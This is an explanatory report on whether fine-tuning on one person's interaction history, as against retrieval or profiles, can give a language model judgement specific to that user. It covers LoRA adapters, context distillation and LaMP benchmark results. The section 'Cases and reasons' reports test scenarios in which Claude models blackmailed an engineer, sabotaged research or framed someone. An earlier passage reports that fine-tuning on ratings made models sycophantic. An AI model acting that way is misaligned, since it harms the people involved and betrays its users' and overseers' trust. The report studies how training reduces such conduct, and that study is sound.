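# Can fine-tuning on a user's interaction history give a model judgement specific to that user?

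## What the question asks, and how a model can be adapted to one person

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to follow, which lets it answer questions, draft letters and give advice. Developers train one model for everyone. Personalisation adapts this shared model to one person, usually by using their interaction history, meaning the record of what they have written, chosen, corrected or approved, with a model or elsewhere. A developer can add the record, or notes drawn from it, to the text the model receives with each request. Alternatively, the developer can change the model itself by training it further on the record, which is called fine-tuning. Most researchers studying either method test whether it improves the answers. This report addresses the narrower question of whether fine-tuning can give a model judgement specific to that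 user, beyond facts and mannerisms.

Suppose Ruth owns a small bookbinding workshop, and for two years an AI assistant has helped her with letters to customers, price quotations, a dispute with her landlord and the choice of a school for her son. Now her oldest employee has begun to make mistakes, six weeks before the largest order of the year is due. Ruth could keep him on the order and check every book herself, move him to simpler jobs without saying why, or tell him plainly what she has seen. None of her past conversations with the assistant were about staff, and sensible people would disagree about which option to choose.

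The model may well have learned facts about Ruth from the record, such as how many people she employs and her landlord's name. It may have learned her writing style (short sentences, no exclamation marks) and her usual topics, so that it treats a question about paper prices as more likely than one about holidays. The record may also contain stated preferences, for instance that letters should never promise a delivery date. A model could get all of this right and still be unable to work out what she should do about the employee. For that it would need her judgement on new cases where people differ. The record shows that she paid a struggling supplier early and turned down a lucrative rush job because the bindings would have suffered. Someone who knew her well might infer from this how she weighs loyalty against the quality of the work, and apply it to a situation she has never described.

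These things are easy to confuse, because a letter to the employee in Ruth's phrasing would feel like her decision whatever decision it contained. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) make the distinction in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, when discussing early models fine-tuned on the writings of particular scholars. Those models picked up style and manner of argument, but the studies did not address what medical treatment the scholars would want. Some systems try to separate these things explicitly. For example, *EpiPersona* (2026) prompts a model to sort what it infers about a user into personality, values, social identity, preferred style and immediate intent.

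Stated preferences come closest to judgement, but they don't cover every case. *FleetPilot* (2026) treats a history as a set of observations, not a complete specification of what the user wants, and notes that the history's relevance varies between requests and over time. The same person can also want different things in different situations. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of a user who casually explores a topic and later must make a critical decision about it.

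### Judgement, and whose standard it has to meet

User-specific judgement is a disposition to settle new cases as this user would, or as suits this user, beyond what holds for people in general. It has to be a disposition because a single correct guess about the employee could be luck. The cases have to be new because otherwise the model could copy an old answer. The comparison with people in general matters because most people agree on many questions, so a model with none of Ruth's history will often be right about her. A later section splits a person's answers into the average answer and the personal remainder.

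*Personalization of Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024), distinguishes adaptation to the general public, to a persona (a group of similar users) and to the individual. If the model advises Ruth to be candid because owners of small workshops tend to favour candour, it has adapted to a persona. The advice may be good, but it is not based on anything Ruth herself has done.

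Medical ethics has an example of the same contrast. Earp and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman, S, who is in a persistent vegetative state and left no instructions. Her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. An older proposal, the Patient Preference Predictor, would use a population survey to infer her wishes from those of people of similar age and background. Earp and colleagues instead propose fine-tuning a language model on S's own writing and records of her past choices. Such a model might predict that S would want artificial feeding to continue even if most women like her would not. The system was hypothetical, and to their knowledge nobody had yet built one. They also report that when the medically right treatment is unclear, surrogates identify the patient's choice only slightly more often than chance. Knowing someone for a long time, which is also a kind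 of interaction history, evidently does not guarantee this sort of judgement.

The two halves of the definition, joined by "or", can lead to different decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes two legal standards for a surrogate deciding for a patient who cannot. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate reconstructs what the patient would have chosen. Under best interests, the surrogate chooses what would be good for the patient. The standards overlap because much of what is good for people consists in getting what they care about, and a best-interests decision can in principle be fully specific to the person. They can require different decisions when someone values one thing that would ruin the other things she values.

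Ruth, unlike S, can speak for herself and overrule the assistant, so she doesn't need a surrogate, but the distinction still affects what a model should learn from her. Suppose the record shows that she twice put off a hard conversation with the landlord, and both times wrote afterwards that the delay had hurt her. A model that decides as Ruth would decide will quietly move the employee to other work, while a model that decides well for Ruth may advise her to talk to him this week. An evaluator can score the first model against her actual choice, but needs something else to score the second, perhaps how matters turned out or what she endorses on reflection.

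Her immediate approval is a poor substitute for either. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to models fine-tuned on users' ratings. They found that the fine-tuning had made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and that people rewarded both traits in short-term evaluations.

### What a relationship adds

Some judgement, such as knowing when Ruth wants to be contradicted, depends on more than the user's character. In the first months she dismissed objections. Then the assistant advised her against sending an angry letter to the landlord. She sent it anyway, regretted it, and asked the assistant to object harder next time she wrote something late at night. Since then she has welcomed objections to plans she has not yet announced, but resented them once she has made a promise to someone.

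A model with relationship-specific judgement would use that history to decide when to press its doubts. It would press them about the employee on an evening when Ruth has told nobody else of her plan, and would not reopen a settled matter the next morning. It could not learn this from her emails to other people, because she may take blunt advice only from her sister, or take it from this assistant only because of what happened over the letter. A different assistant with a perfect description of her temperament would still have to find out how much she trusts it.

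### Where the history sits

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights and its input. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training has adjusted. The input contains the current question, the developer's instructions and any notes about the user, and it must fit into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. Answering a question does not change the weights, so the model starts each conversation with nothing from the last one unless software adds it to the input.

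Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights in small steps to fit training examples. For Ruth, each example might pair a customer's letter with the reply she finally sent. The adjustments make the model give a higher probability to each word of her reply, given the letter and the words before it. This objective doesn't single out judgement. Learning her spelling habits and the landlord's name also improves the model's predictions, and these details appear far more often than hard decisions do.

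Changing every weight for every user would mean storing a full copy of the model per person. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which they designed for switching one model between tasks. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. A matrix W turns a list of numbers x into another list, Wx. LoRA freezes W and trains a correction beside it:

output = Wx + BAx

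If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands these to d numbers. In GPT-3, the 2020 model in Hu and colleagues' largest example, d can be 12,288. A square matrix of that size holds about 151 million numbers, while A and B with r = 4 hold about 98,000 in total. B starts at zero, which *BaLoRA* (2026) describes as usual practice, so the correction adds nothing before training.

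With r = 4 and corrections to only some of the matrices, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each adapted version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions then need about 354 gigabytes, including the shared model, instead of 35 terabytes. An operator can add BA to W, subtract it to recover the original model, and then add another pair's product. If each pair is trained on one person's data, the result is a per-user adapter. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this design from a single adapter trained on everyone's data.

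Some designs fall in between. Kirk and colleagues trained the shared weights on many people's ratings and also learned a sequence of ten vectors for each user, which the system places before each of that user's requests. The vectors enter with the input, but they are learned in training and contain no readable text about the user, so they belong with the weights.

The other route leaves the model's weights unchanged. In retrieval, a search program picks items from the user's history, usually by how similar their subject is to the question's, and adds them to the input. Ranking by subject is a handicap for the question about the employee, because Ruth has never discussed staff, and the early payment to the supplier is relevant only to someone who already sees it as a case of loyalty. A profile is a written summary of the user that goes into the input instead of the retrieved items. Kirk and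 colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write one for each participant from demographic details, stated preferences and past conversations. A profile saves space but loses detail, and whoever writes it has to guess which details will matter.

Memory features in commercial assistants combine these techniques. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a retrieval search over past chats and a set of saved topics that the user can read and edit. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process in ChatGPT that reads many past conversations and keeps a synthesis of them up to date. OpenAI evaluates whether the model carries facts forward, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. In one example that goes slightly further, the model plans a trip to Singapore and plays down the crowded food halls because the user dislikes cramped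 seating. This applies a known preference to a new place, which is some way short of settling a dilemma on which the user has expressed no preference.

| Method | Where the history sits | What remains after someone deletes the history |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the input | In the context window, during the request | Nothing |
| Retrieval | In a store outside the model; selected items enter the context window | Nothing |
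| Profile | In a summary, which enters the context window | The summary |
| Memory feature | In past chats and in saved notes | Often the saved notes |
| Per-user adapter | In the extra weights B and A | The adapter, with whatever training put into it |

Memory features can be mistaken for fine-tuning. Both Anthropic's help page and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warn that deleting a conversation may not delete a memory made from it. So if Ruth deletes her chats and the assistant's answers still seem to reflect how she thinks, it may be using a saved note. Judgement counts as trained in only if it remains when the input contains neither her history nor any notes. The provider's ordinary model training doesn't produce judgement specific to one user either. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if a setting allows it, but those models serve everyone.

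### Three claims to keep apart

Someone who reports that personalisation works may mean only that the user's history helps at all. Comparing answers with and without the history is enough to show this.

A past case can improve an answer simply by being a decent example of the task, whoever it came from, so the claim that a user's history helps because it is theirs is stronger than the claim that it helps. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the survey's) uses this distinction to choose which records to retrieve. The method measures how much a set of records raises the probability of the user's real answer, compared with no records. It then replaces one record with records from other users, matched on task, subject, relevance to the question and length, but not on what the other person did. The user's own record is credited only with what it adds beyond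 these replacements, and only if the whole set does better than no records. Without that last condition, a harmful set could score well because the replacements did even more harm.

To apply the test to Ruth, we would replace the record of her early payment to the supplier with that of another owner who dropped a supplier in similar trouble. If the model's advice about the employee improves just as much, Ruth's own conduct contributed nothing to the improvement. If it improves less, some of the original improvement was specific to her. That part might still come from matching her phrasing, so the test has to score the decision separately from the prose.

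The remaining claim is that training on the history helps in a way that supplying it in context would not. Gârbacea asserts something similar, that prompts can steer surface behaviour but struggle to reshape the underlying reasoning, which training can modify more deeply. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied people using assistants personalised through summaries and questionnaires in the prompt, and leaves open whether fine-tuning on user data would produce qualitatively different behaviour. A fair test would train one model on the history, give another the same history in context, and compare their decisions on new cases.

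In PRISM-X, each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which: an unpersonalised model, a model prompted with information about the participant, a model fine-tuned on ratings pooled from many people, and a model fine-tuned with a component for that participant's own ratings. The individually tuned model clearly beat the prompted one but only marginally beat the one trained on pooled ratings, so most of the benefit of training did not depend on whose ratings were used. The win over prompting also doesn't show that a person's history works better in the weights than in the prompt, because the prompted model had not been trained on anyone's ratings from the study. Kirk and colleagues measured which model people liked, and such a comparison can strongly favour fine-tuning without addressing Ruth's question about her employee.

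## How learning in the weights differs from reading in context

Suppose one copy of a model has Ruth's whole history in its input, and another has been trained on that history. Both have the same information, so any difference in their advice about the employee must come from how they use it. One kind of training aims to remove this difference.

### Training a model to act as if it had read something

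Context distillation trains a model to behave as it would with a given text in its context, even when the text is absent. Researchers also call this self-distillation because the model serves as its own teacher.

The developer starts with two copies of the model: a teacher, which has Ruth's history in its input, and a student, which doesn't. Both get the same question, such as how to answer a customer who wants a discount. At each point in the answer, both copies compute a probability for every possible next word. The teacher's weights stay fixed, while training adjusts the student's weights, or only those of an adapter, to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. After many such questions, the student answers roughly as if it had the history in its input.

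The usual measure of the distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the teacher gives option i the probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, then

divergence = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose the question about the employee had only two possible answers. The teacher gives a probability of 80% to speaking plainly and 20% to quietly moving him to other work, while the student starts at 50% for each. The divergence is 0.8 × log₂(1.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.4), or about 0.28 bits. It reaches zero only when the student also gives 80% and 20%. In real training, the developer sums the divergence over the words of each answer and averages it over many questions.

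At zero divergence, the student gives the same answers as the prompted teacher, including the bad ones. If the teacher's answers treat Ruth's early payment to the supplier as carelessness with money, the student's advice will rest on the same assumption. The judgement would be in the student's weights, and the provider would no longer pay to process two years of letters with every request, but the student would have no judgement that the teacher lacked.

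In practice, the student never matches the teacher perfectly, and it may depart from the teacher on questions unlike those in training. If every training question concerned customers, a low divergence is weak evidence that the student matches the teacher on questions about staff. A departure could by chance bring the student closer to Ruth's judgement, but the training does not push it in that direction.

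Ordinary fine-tuning, unlike distillation, trains the model to predict what Ruth actually wrote or chose. Even with all her earlier letters in context, a model may give her next reply a low probability, and training on that reply raises it. So the argument about distillation doesn't rule out fine-tuning on her record working better than reading it in context.

### How much training could add

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, put a limit on how much better it could do. They measure what data are worth to a model in bits saved on new questions. If the model gives Ruth's actual choice a probability of one quarter without her history and one half with it, the history has saved one bit. Their main result is an equation that holds on average, whether the data sit in the input or in the weights:

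gain = information stored about the answer + prior repair − decoding loss

The information stored is how much the material the model retains narrows down the answer. Prior repair is a correction to the model's general expectations, and even a history with nothing relevant in it can supply one. Chlon and Huang use prior repair to explain an earlier finding that worked examples help a model even when their answers are random, since the examples still show the format and the subject. Decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one it could have made from what it retained.

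We can apply the equation to a population of users by treating each user's history as one set of data. Prior repair then covers what holds for users in general, for example that few workshop owners would dismiss someone six weeks before a large order. The model could learn that from another owner's record. Only the stored information can distinguish Ruth from other owners, so a large gain from training on her record could still reflect very little of her judgement.

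If the whole history fits in the context window and the model retains it, the equation implies that fine-tuning on that history can outperform reading it by at most the decoding loss of the reading. Fine-tuning adds no information beyond what the history contains, so it can only help the model make better use of what was already in its context.

How much fine-tuning can add depends on how well the model already uses the text in its window. Chlon and Huang trained a small model to pick up numerical patterns from examples in its input. As long as the examples fitted in the window, every fine-tuning schedule they tried made its predictions worse, and they estimated that no fine-tuning could have added more than 0.27 to 0.43 bits per query. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, used its window less well. Fine-tuning it on Shakespeare passages that fitted in the window improved its predictions by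 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) compared with reading them there. Chlon and Huang attribute this advantage to fine-tuning correcting the model's general expectations about such passages, which reading had not fully done. Learning what Ruth's letters are generally like would be closer to learning style than judgement.

Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage when the history is too long for the context window. When the small model could read only the last 8 examples, fine-tuning began to outperform reading in context at 128 examples. With a window of 16, this happened at 256. By 1,024 examples, fine-tuning saved 10.7 bits per query, close to the maximum of 11.5, while the gain from reading had stopped growing. However, the model in this comparison could not see the older examples, and retrieval could bring some of them back. Current models also have much larger windows,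 so many users' histories would fit.

Training might also handle many small corrections better than reading in context does. Over two years, Ruth may have softened three hundred of the assistant's draft refusals by a few words each. No single edit reveals much, and a model with all of them in its input may underweight the tendency. Training makes a slight adjustment for each edit, and these add up. In Chlon and Huang's terms, this would reduce decoding loss. This is one reason to train on a user's follow-up messages, as some experiments in a later section do.

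Some of what Ruth does may follow a pattern that no one, including her, can put into words. A written profile has to leave such a pattern out. Training on her history doesn't require anyone to state the pattern, but neither does giving the model her full history as input. This is therefore a reason to prefer training to a profile, but not to reading the whole history in context.

Bits are also an imperfect measure of judgement. Chlon and Huang gave the same 128 labelled rows of data to a model that read them in context and to XGBoost, a standard method that trains decision trees. On a data set of speech sounds, the reading model scored better in bits because its probabilities were better calibrated, but XGBoost's labels were slightly more accurate. If Ruth wants to know what to do about the employee, the accuracy of the decision may matter more to her than the calibration of the probabilities.

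### The same facts, trained or read

The limit is the most that fine-tuning could gain over reading. Fine-tuning may also do worse than reading, if what the model learns in training does not carry over to questions put in a different way. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. They gave the model the same information either through fine-tuning or in its input, then checked which inferences it could draw. Most of the material used invented words, so that the model could not already know the answers. They scored the model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, except for the invented procedure in the last row of the table.

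| Material | Inference tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of fictional celebrities | From the description back to the name | Reading nearly perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | The same comparison the other way round | Reading somewhat better |
| 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | The conclusion that follows | Reading much better, fine-tuning above chance |
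| 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with the real words replaced | Reversals, deductions, and facts about categories that the articles barely mention | Reading better overall, but by little on the barely mentioned categories |
| An invented procedure for transforming formulas | New combinations of its rules | Reading better, especially with few examples |

The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing on the celebrities. In its training data, some names had appeared only before their descriptions, and others had appeared both before and after. For every description in the test, the model preferred a name that had come after a description in training. It had learned which names tend to follow descriptions, and this overrode what it had learned about the people.

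Fine-tuning did better on the articles about animals and objects, where it produced some correct reversals without help. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts supported these reversals, since a model that has learned that eagles have wings has another way to conclude that eagles are birds. The facts in a personal history are also related, so the celebrity test probably exaggerates how much trouble fine-tuning would have with Ruth's record. Even with the articles, reading in context still did clearly better on reversals and deductions.

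Reading in context worked better than fine-tuning, even though the comparison slightly favoured fine-tuning in one respect. For the largest data sets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the input, partly because the documents repeated one another and partly because longer inputs interfered with the model's answers. This interference means that a history can fit in the context window but still be too long for the model to use well.

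Lampinen and colleagues also found a remedy. They had the model draw inferences from the information while it was in the input, then added these inferences to the training data. In one version, the model rephrased and reversed each sentence. In another, it had the whole data set in its input and worked through what each document implied when combined with the rest. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set did much better than fine-tuning on the original, and in many tests it also beat reading in context.

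This result need not conflict with the argument that a student cannot outdo its teacher, because the prompted model in these tests had to answer at once, while the enlarged training set contained the results of a long period of reasoning. A fairer comparison would use a prompted model that had first worked through the documents in the same way and kept its notes. Enlarging the training set draws inferences from the data before the question arrives, without adding new information, and either fine-tuning or prompting could benefit from doing this in advance.

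For Ruth, the remedy would mean asking a model to write out what her decisions imply. It might note that she paid the supplier early and turned down the rush job, and conclude that she gives up money to protect people and work she cares about. Training on that conclusion would make it available to the model when it answers the question about the employee. However, the model can't derive Ruth's motive from her decisions the way it can derive the correct reversal of a comparison. She may have paid early because no one else sells that leather, and training would store a wrong guess in the weights as firmly as a right one.

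Lampinen and colleagues used a single model, which is now old, and did not test newer models that reason at length before they answer. They also tested only knowledge and procedures, where the answer follows from logic. Their results are a reason to expect that fine-tuning teaches narrowly, but they don't establish how far this applies to judgement.

### What training can erase

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities a model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The training objective counts only errors on the new examples, so it does not protect the weights that other abilities depend on. A common precaution is to mix in examples of the skills worth keeping. Lampinen and colleagues, for instance, added questions and answers to their articles so that fine-tuning would not make the model worse at answering questions.

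Chlon and Huang describe the problem as one of shared space, since fine-tuning all of a model's weights writes the new data into the same fixed number of bits that hold everything the model learned before. A per-user adapter avoids this conflict because it has its own weights, and removing it restores the original model. The adapter is also unlikely to run short of space. The rank-4 correction to a single GPT-3 matrix in the previous section has about 98,000 numbers, which can hold about 1.6 million bits at 16 bits each.

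But while the adapter is switched on, it changes the model's output on every question. If Ruth's history is mostly price quotations and polite replies to customers, an adapter trained on it may make the model answer a hard question about a colleague in the style of a customer letter. Training the adapter on each new week of routine letters may also make it gradually lose what it learned from a request Ruth made only once, for stronger objections to anything she writes late at night. A prompted model can miss the same request if it falls outside the window or the search doesn't find it, but the request stays intact in the record.

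### Cases and reasons

The closest evidence on whether training can instil judgement comes from attempts to make AI models behave ethically towards everyone. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses unethical behaviour by Anthropic's Claude models in fictional scenarios that gave the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. The model sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests.

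The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, in which the assistant always resisted the temptation. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses to such scenarios with extra instructions in the input, for example telling the assistant to weigh its role carefully and oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. These responses tended to explain the ethical considerations as well as make the right choice, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. This is in effect context distillation, except that the model trains on sampled answers instead of probabilities, and it shows that the method can turn an instruction into a lasting disposition.

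Training on less similar examples worked at least as well. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, so the assistant had no temptation of its own to resist. Three million tokens of this advice matched the effect of about 85 million tokens of the tempting scenarios. Claude had rewritten every response with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why, in its input. Without that step, the rate was 19%, barely below where it started. The dilemmas therefore had little effect without the rewritten answers, although the rewriting may have improved other things about the answers besides the reasons they gave.

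The two kinds of training differed most on broader audits, which checked for misconduct in situations unlike the tests. Training on the tempting scenarios improved the test scores but did not reduce misconduct on the audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall result on the audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved much more often than later models. An evaluator who looked only at cases similar to its training data would have overestimated what it had learned.

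Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. Training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and models that recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better. But the models gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. Similarly, a model trained on Ruth's history might describe her values accurately when asked about her but not apply them when she asks what to do.

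Other researchers have had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about badly behaved AI made a model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents. The effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, and it did not appear in more realistic tests of conversation and independent work. Documents about well-behaved AI also made little difference on those tests. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefit of their documents lasted through later training. The two teams used different models and documents, which may explain the disagreement.

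Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, judges from work at Anthropic that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update sets out research priorities and does not report an experiment, but it comes from inside the company that reported the successes above. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report better generalisation in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods for ten known failures, including deception and flattery, and the best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for and in longer simulated conversations. However, the agents could try many methods against public benchmarks for each failure. No such benchmark exists for Ruth's judgement, and building one would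 require keeping many of her decisions out of the training data.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why reasons might matter so much. The researchers trained models on documents that discuss a specification of the model's intended values, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. The examples were compatible with both sets of values, and the earlier training determined which set the model learned.

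Ruth's record has the same problem. It consists mostly of cases, such as the letters she sent, the prices she agreed to and the drafts she changed. It contains few reasons like her remark that the rush job would have spoiled the bindings. Her early payment to the supplier could be explained equally well by loyalty or prudence. When the record fits both explanations, a fine-tuned model is likely to favour the one its earlier training makes more probable, which will usually be the one that is true of people in general. It would then repeat Ruth's past choices for an average workshop owner's reasons, and the difference would show only in a new case where those reasons and hers led to different choices.

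So we should expect an adapter trained on such a history to do well on new customer letters and much less well on the question about the employee. Adding reasons should help, whether Ruth supplies them or a model infers them and she corrects its guesses. But this is uncertain for a single person, because Kutasov and colleagues used millions of tokens to teach widely shared values that already appeared in many books and arguments in Claude's training data. Ruth's way of weighing loyalty against quality may not have appeared there. A few pages of her reasons would also fit in a prompt, so a model could use them without fine-tuning.

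## Per-user adapters against retrieval, and the wrong-user test

Researchers have trained adapters on the records of thousands of individual people and compared the results with retrieval. Most used LaMP (Language Model Personalization), a benchmark that pairs each question with the user's earlier items of the same kind. How much we can learn about judgement from these comparisons depends on the questions used.

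### What the LaMP tasks ask for

*Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) includes a sample item from the product-rating task. The model sees up to four of a user's earlier reviews with their scores, such as 5 out of 5 for a book full of twists and turns. It then sees a new review by the same user, which calls a book fantastic and a touching story of growing up, and must predict the user's score for that book from 1 to 5.

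The task gives the model a user's review of a book and asks it to predict the user's star rating. The review already contains the user's judgement, so the model only has to convert it into a rating. Knowing whether the user gives five stars to any enjoyable book or only to exceptional ones helps with that. Predicting the rating from a description of a book the user had not yet reviewed would test judgement much more directly.

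| Task | What the model must produce | What a history can mainly teach |
|---|---|---|
| Citation identification | Which of two papers the user cited | Topic |
| News categorisation | One of 15 categories for an article the user wrote | Topic |
| Movie tagging | One of 15 tags for a film, from its description | Labelling habits, perhaps some judgement |
| Product rating | A score from 1 to 5, from the user's review | How the user applies the scale |
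| News headlines, scholarly titles, email subjects | A heading for the user's text | Style |
| Tweet paraphrasing | The tweet in the user's own manner | Style |

Movie tagging comes closest to judgement. Tags such as "sci-fi", "dystopia" and "based on a book" could all fit the same film, so users can reasonably choose different ones. But if someone tags half of all films "based on a book", their choices are easy to predict without knowing what they value in a film. The writing tasks are further from judgement. They are usually scored with ROUGE-1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words the model's text shares with what the user wrote.

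No LaMP task requires the model to judge what a user ought to do. Each user also appears in only one kind of task, so a high score cannot show that something learned from Ruth's letters to suppliers would carry over to a question about staff. The benchmark can show whether training picks up simpler patterns in a user's behaviour, and whether it does so better than retrieval.

### A private adapter on top of a shared one

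The standard method for per-user adapters is One PEFT Per User (PEFT is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA). In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained in two stages. They first trained an adapter on many users' records to teach the model the task, such as answering with one of the 15 tags. They then merged this adapter into the model, froze the result, trained a private adapter on one person's earlier records, and tested it on questions from that person's later records. For each task, they tested the 100 users with the longest histories and left those users out of the first stage.

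The first stage, training on other people's records, can produce large gains that have nothing to do with the individual user. In a test by Geyko and colleagues, a model without this training tagged 27.8% of films correctly when given four of each user's own records. After the training, the same model tagged 46.8% correctly without seeing anything from the user. Beating a prompted model that lacks this training is therefore weak evidence of personalisation, as in PRISM-X.

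In the 2024 experiments, Tan and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023. With only the shared training, it tagged 47.8% of films as the user had. Adding a private adapter raised this to 60.0%, adding four retrieved records instead raised it to 62.2%, and adding both raised it to 64.5%. Four retrieved records also beat the private adapter alone in four of the other six tasks, all but product ratings and scholarly titles. Adding the adapter to four retrieved records improved the main score in every task, though the headline score rose only from 0.198 to 0.199.

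Retrieval should do worse when nothing in the history resembles the question, as with Ruth's question about her employee. Tan and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the 100 records least similar to each question. With one record retrieved from these, accuracy on citations fell to 62.6%. It had been 65.9% with the full history, the same as the model without any personal data. An adapter trained on the least similar records kept the 68.3% it had reached with the full history. However, it lost about half of its advantage over the unpersonalised model on scholarly titles and nearly all of it on tweets.

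This is weak evidence that training can use records that retrieval cannot. The citation test had 123 questions, so the adapter beat the unpersonalised model by only three answers. The least similar records were also still papers by the same author, whereas Ruth's question differs in kind from everything in her record.

In the one movie-tagging case that Tan and colleagues describe in detail, the adapter picked up that the user often chose "based on a book", which retrieval of a few records had missed. Another of their experiments suggests that the adapters learned which kinds of film a user gives which tags, not just which tags each user chose most often. Accuracy was 47.8% without a private adapter, 49.9% with adapters trained on the users' tags alone, 48.6% with film descriptions alone, and 60.0% with both. The low score for tags alone may also be partly because a bare list of tags is a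 poor format to learn from.

Tan and colleagues also compared the private adapters with one another using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Different users' adapters mostly scored between 0.4 and 0.7, so they had much of their structure in common. Some of this similarity might come from a shared starting point, but it may also be because private training partly gives the model more practice at the task, which anyone's records could provide.

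### Retrieval, training, or both

Salemi and Zamani (2025), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Privacy-Preserving Personalization*, ran a much larger comparison, with 37,560 adapters for FlanT5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion weights. To protect privacy they used no data from other users, so there was no shared first stage. Averaged over seven LaMP tasks, the relative gains over the unpersonalised model were:

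| Method | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Per-user training | 1.07% |
| Retrieval | 14.92% |
| Both | 15.98% |

On movie tagging, retrieval raised accuracy from 35.9% to 43.0%, and training raised it to 36.0%. The retrieval results come from the best of four retrieval methods, which picks a search method to suit each question. Plain word matching reached 38.7% on movie tagging and did slightly worse than no personalisation on scholarly titles and tweets.

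The gap exaggerates how much more retrieval reveals about the person. Without a shared first stage, the retrieved records also show the model what a good answer looks like, and another user's records could partly do the same. The adapters were also sometimes trained on a different task from the one they were tested on. For citations, the histories contain papers but no record of choices between two candidates, so Salemi and Zamani trained each adapter to write the user's abstracts from their titles. This barely improved accuracy at choosing citations, which went from 50.2% to at most 50.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

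Salemi and Zamani suggest that the adapters did poorly because most users had too few records. In five of the seven tasks, training was more likely to help users with longer histories. Retrieval was less likely to help these users overall, perhaps because the right record is harder to find in a larger collection. However, they scored each user only as improved or worsened and left out users whose results did not change, so the analysis cannot show how much a longer history helps.

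On movie tagging, Geyko and colleagues found that users with fewer than 100 records gained between 0 and 4 points on average from a private adapter, while the eight users with 100 or more gained 17. Two years of correspondence would give Ruth enough records for the second group, but far fewer hard decisions.

Scholarly titles did not follow the pattern. Of the 18 users whose results got worse, 17 were not the main author of most papers in their history. Salemi and Zamani suspect that the longest histories belong to senior researchers whose co-authors did the writing. An assistant's history with its user has a similar problem, because the assistant drafted many of the letters. Training on letters that Ruth approved but did not write may teach the model its own habits.

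### Adapters from a profile, and better starting points

Later methods try to learn from many users how to build an adapter for one. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Profile-to-PEFT, which uses a second neural network to generate an adapter from a written summary of the user and a few retrieved records. An encoder turns this description into a list of numbers, from which the second network computes the matrices A and B for each place in the model where an adapter goes. The researchers trained this network on many users to generate adapters that help the model predict what those users wrote or chose next. It can then generate an adapter for a new user without further training, in about half a second instead of 20 seconds.

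One of this experiment's baselines is a useful comparison here because it puts nearly the whole history in the model's input. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, and the figures are average accuracies on citations, news categories and movie tags.

| Method | Randomly chosen users | Users unlike the rest |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 50.5% | 53.2% |
| Adapter trained on the user's history | 56.8% | 52.8% |
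| Full history in the input | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Adapter generated from a profile | 58.0% | 58.1% |

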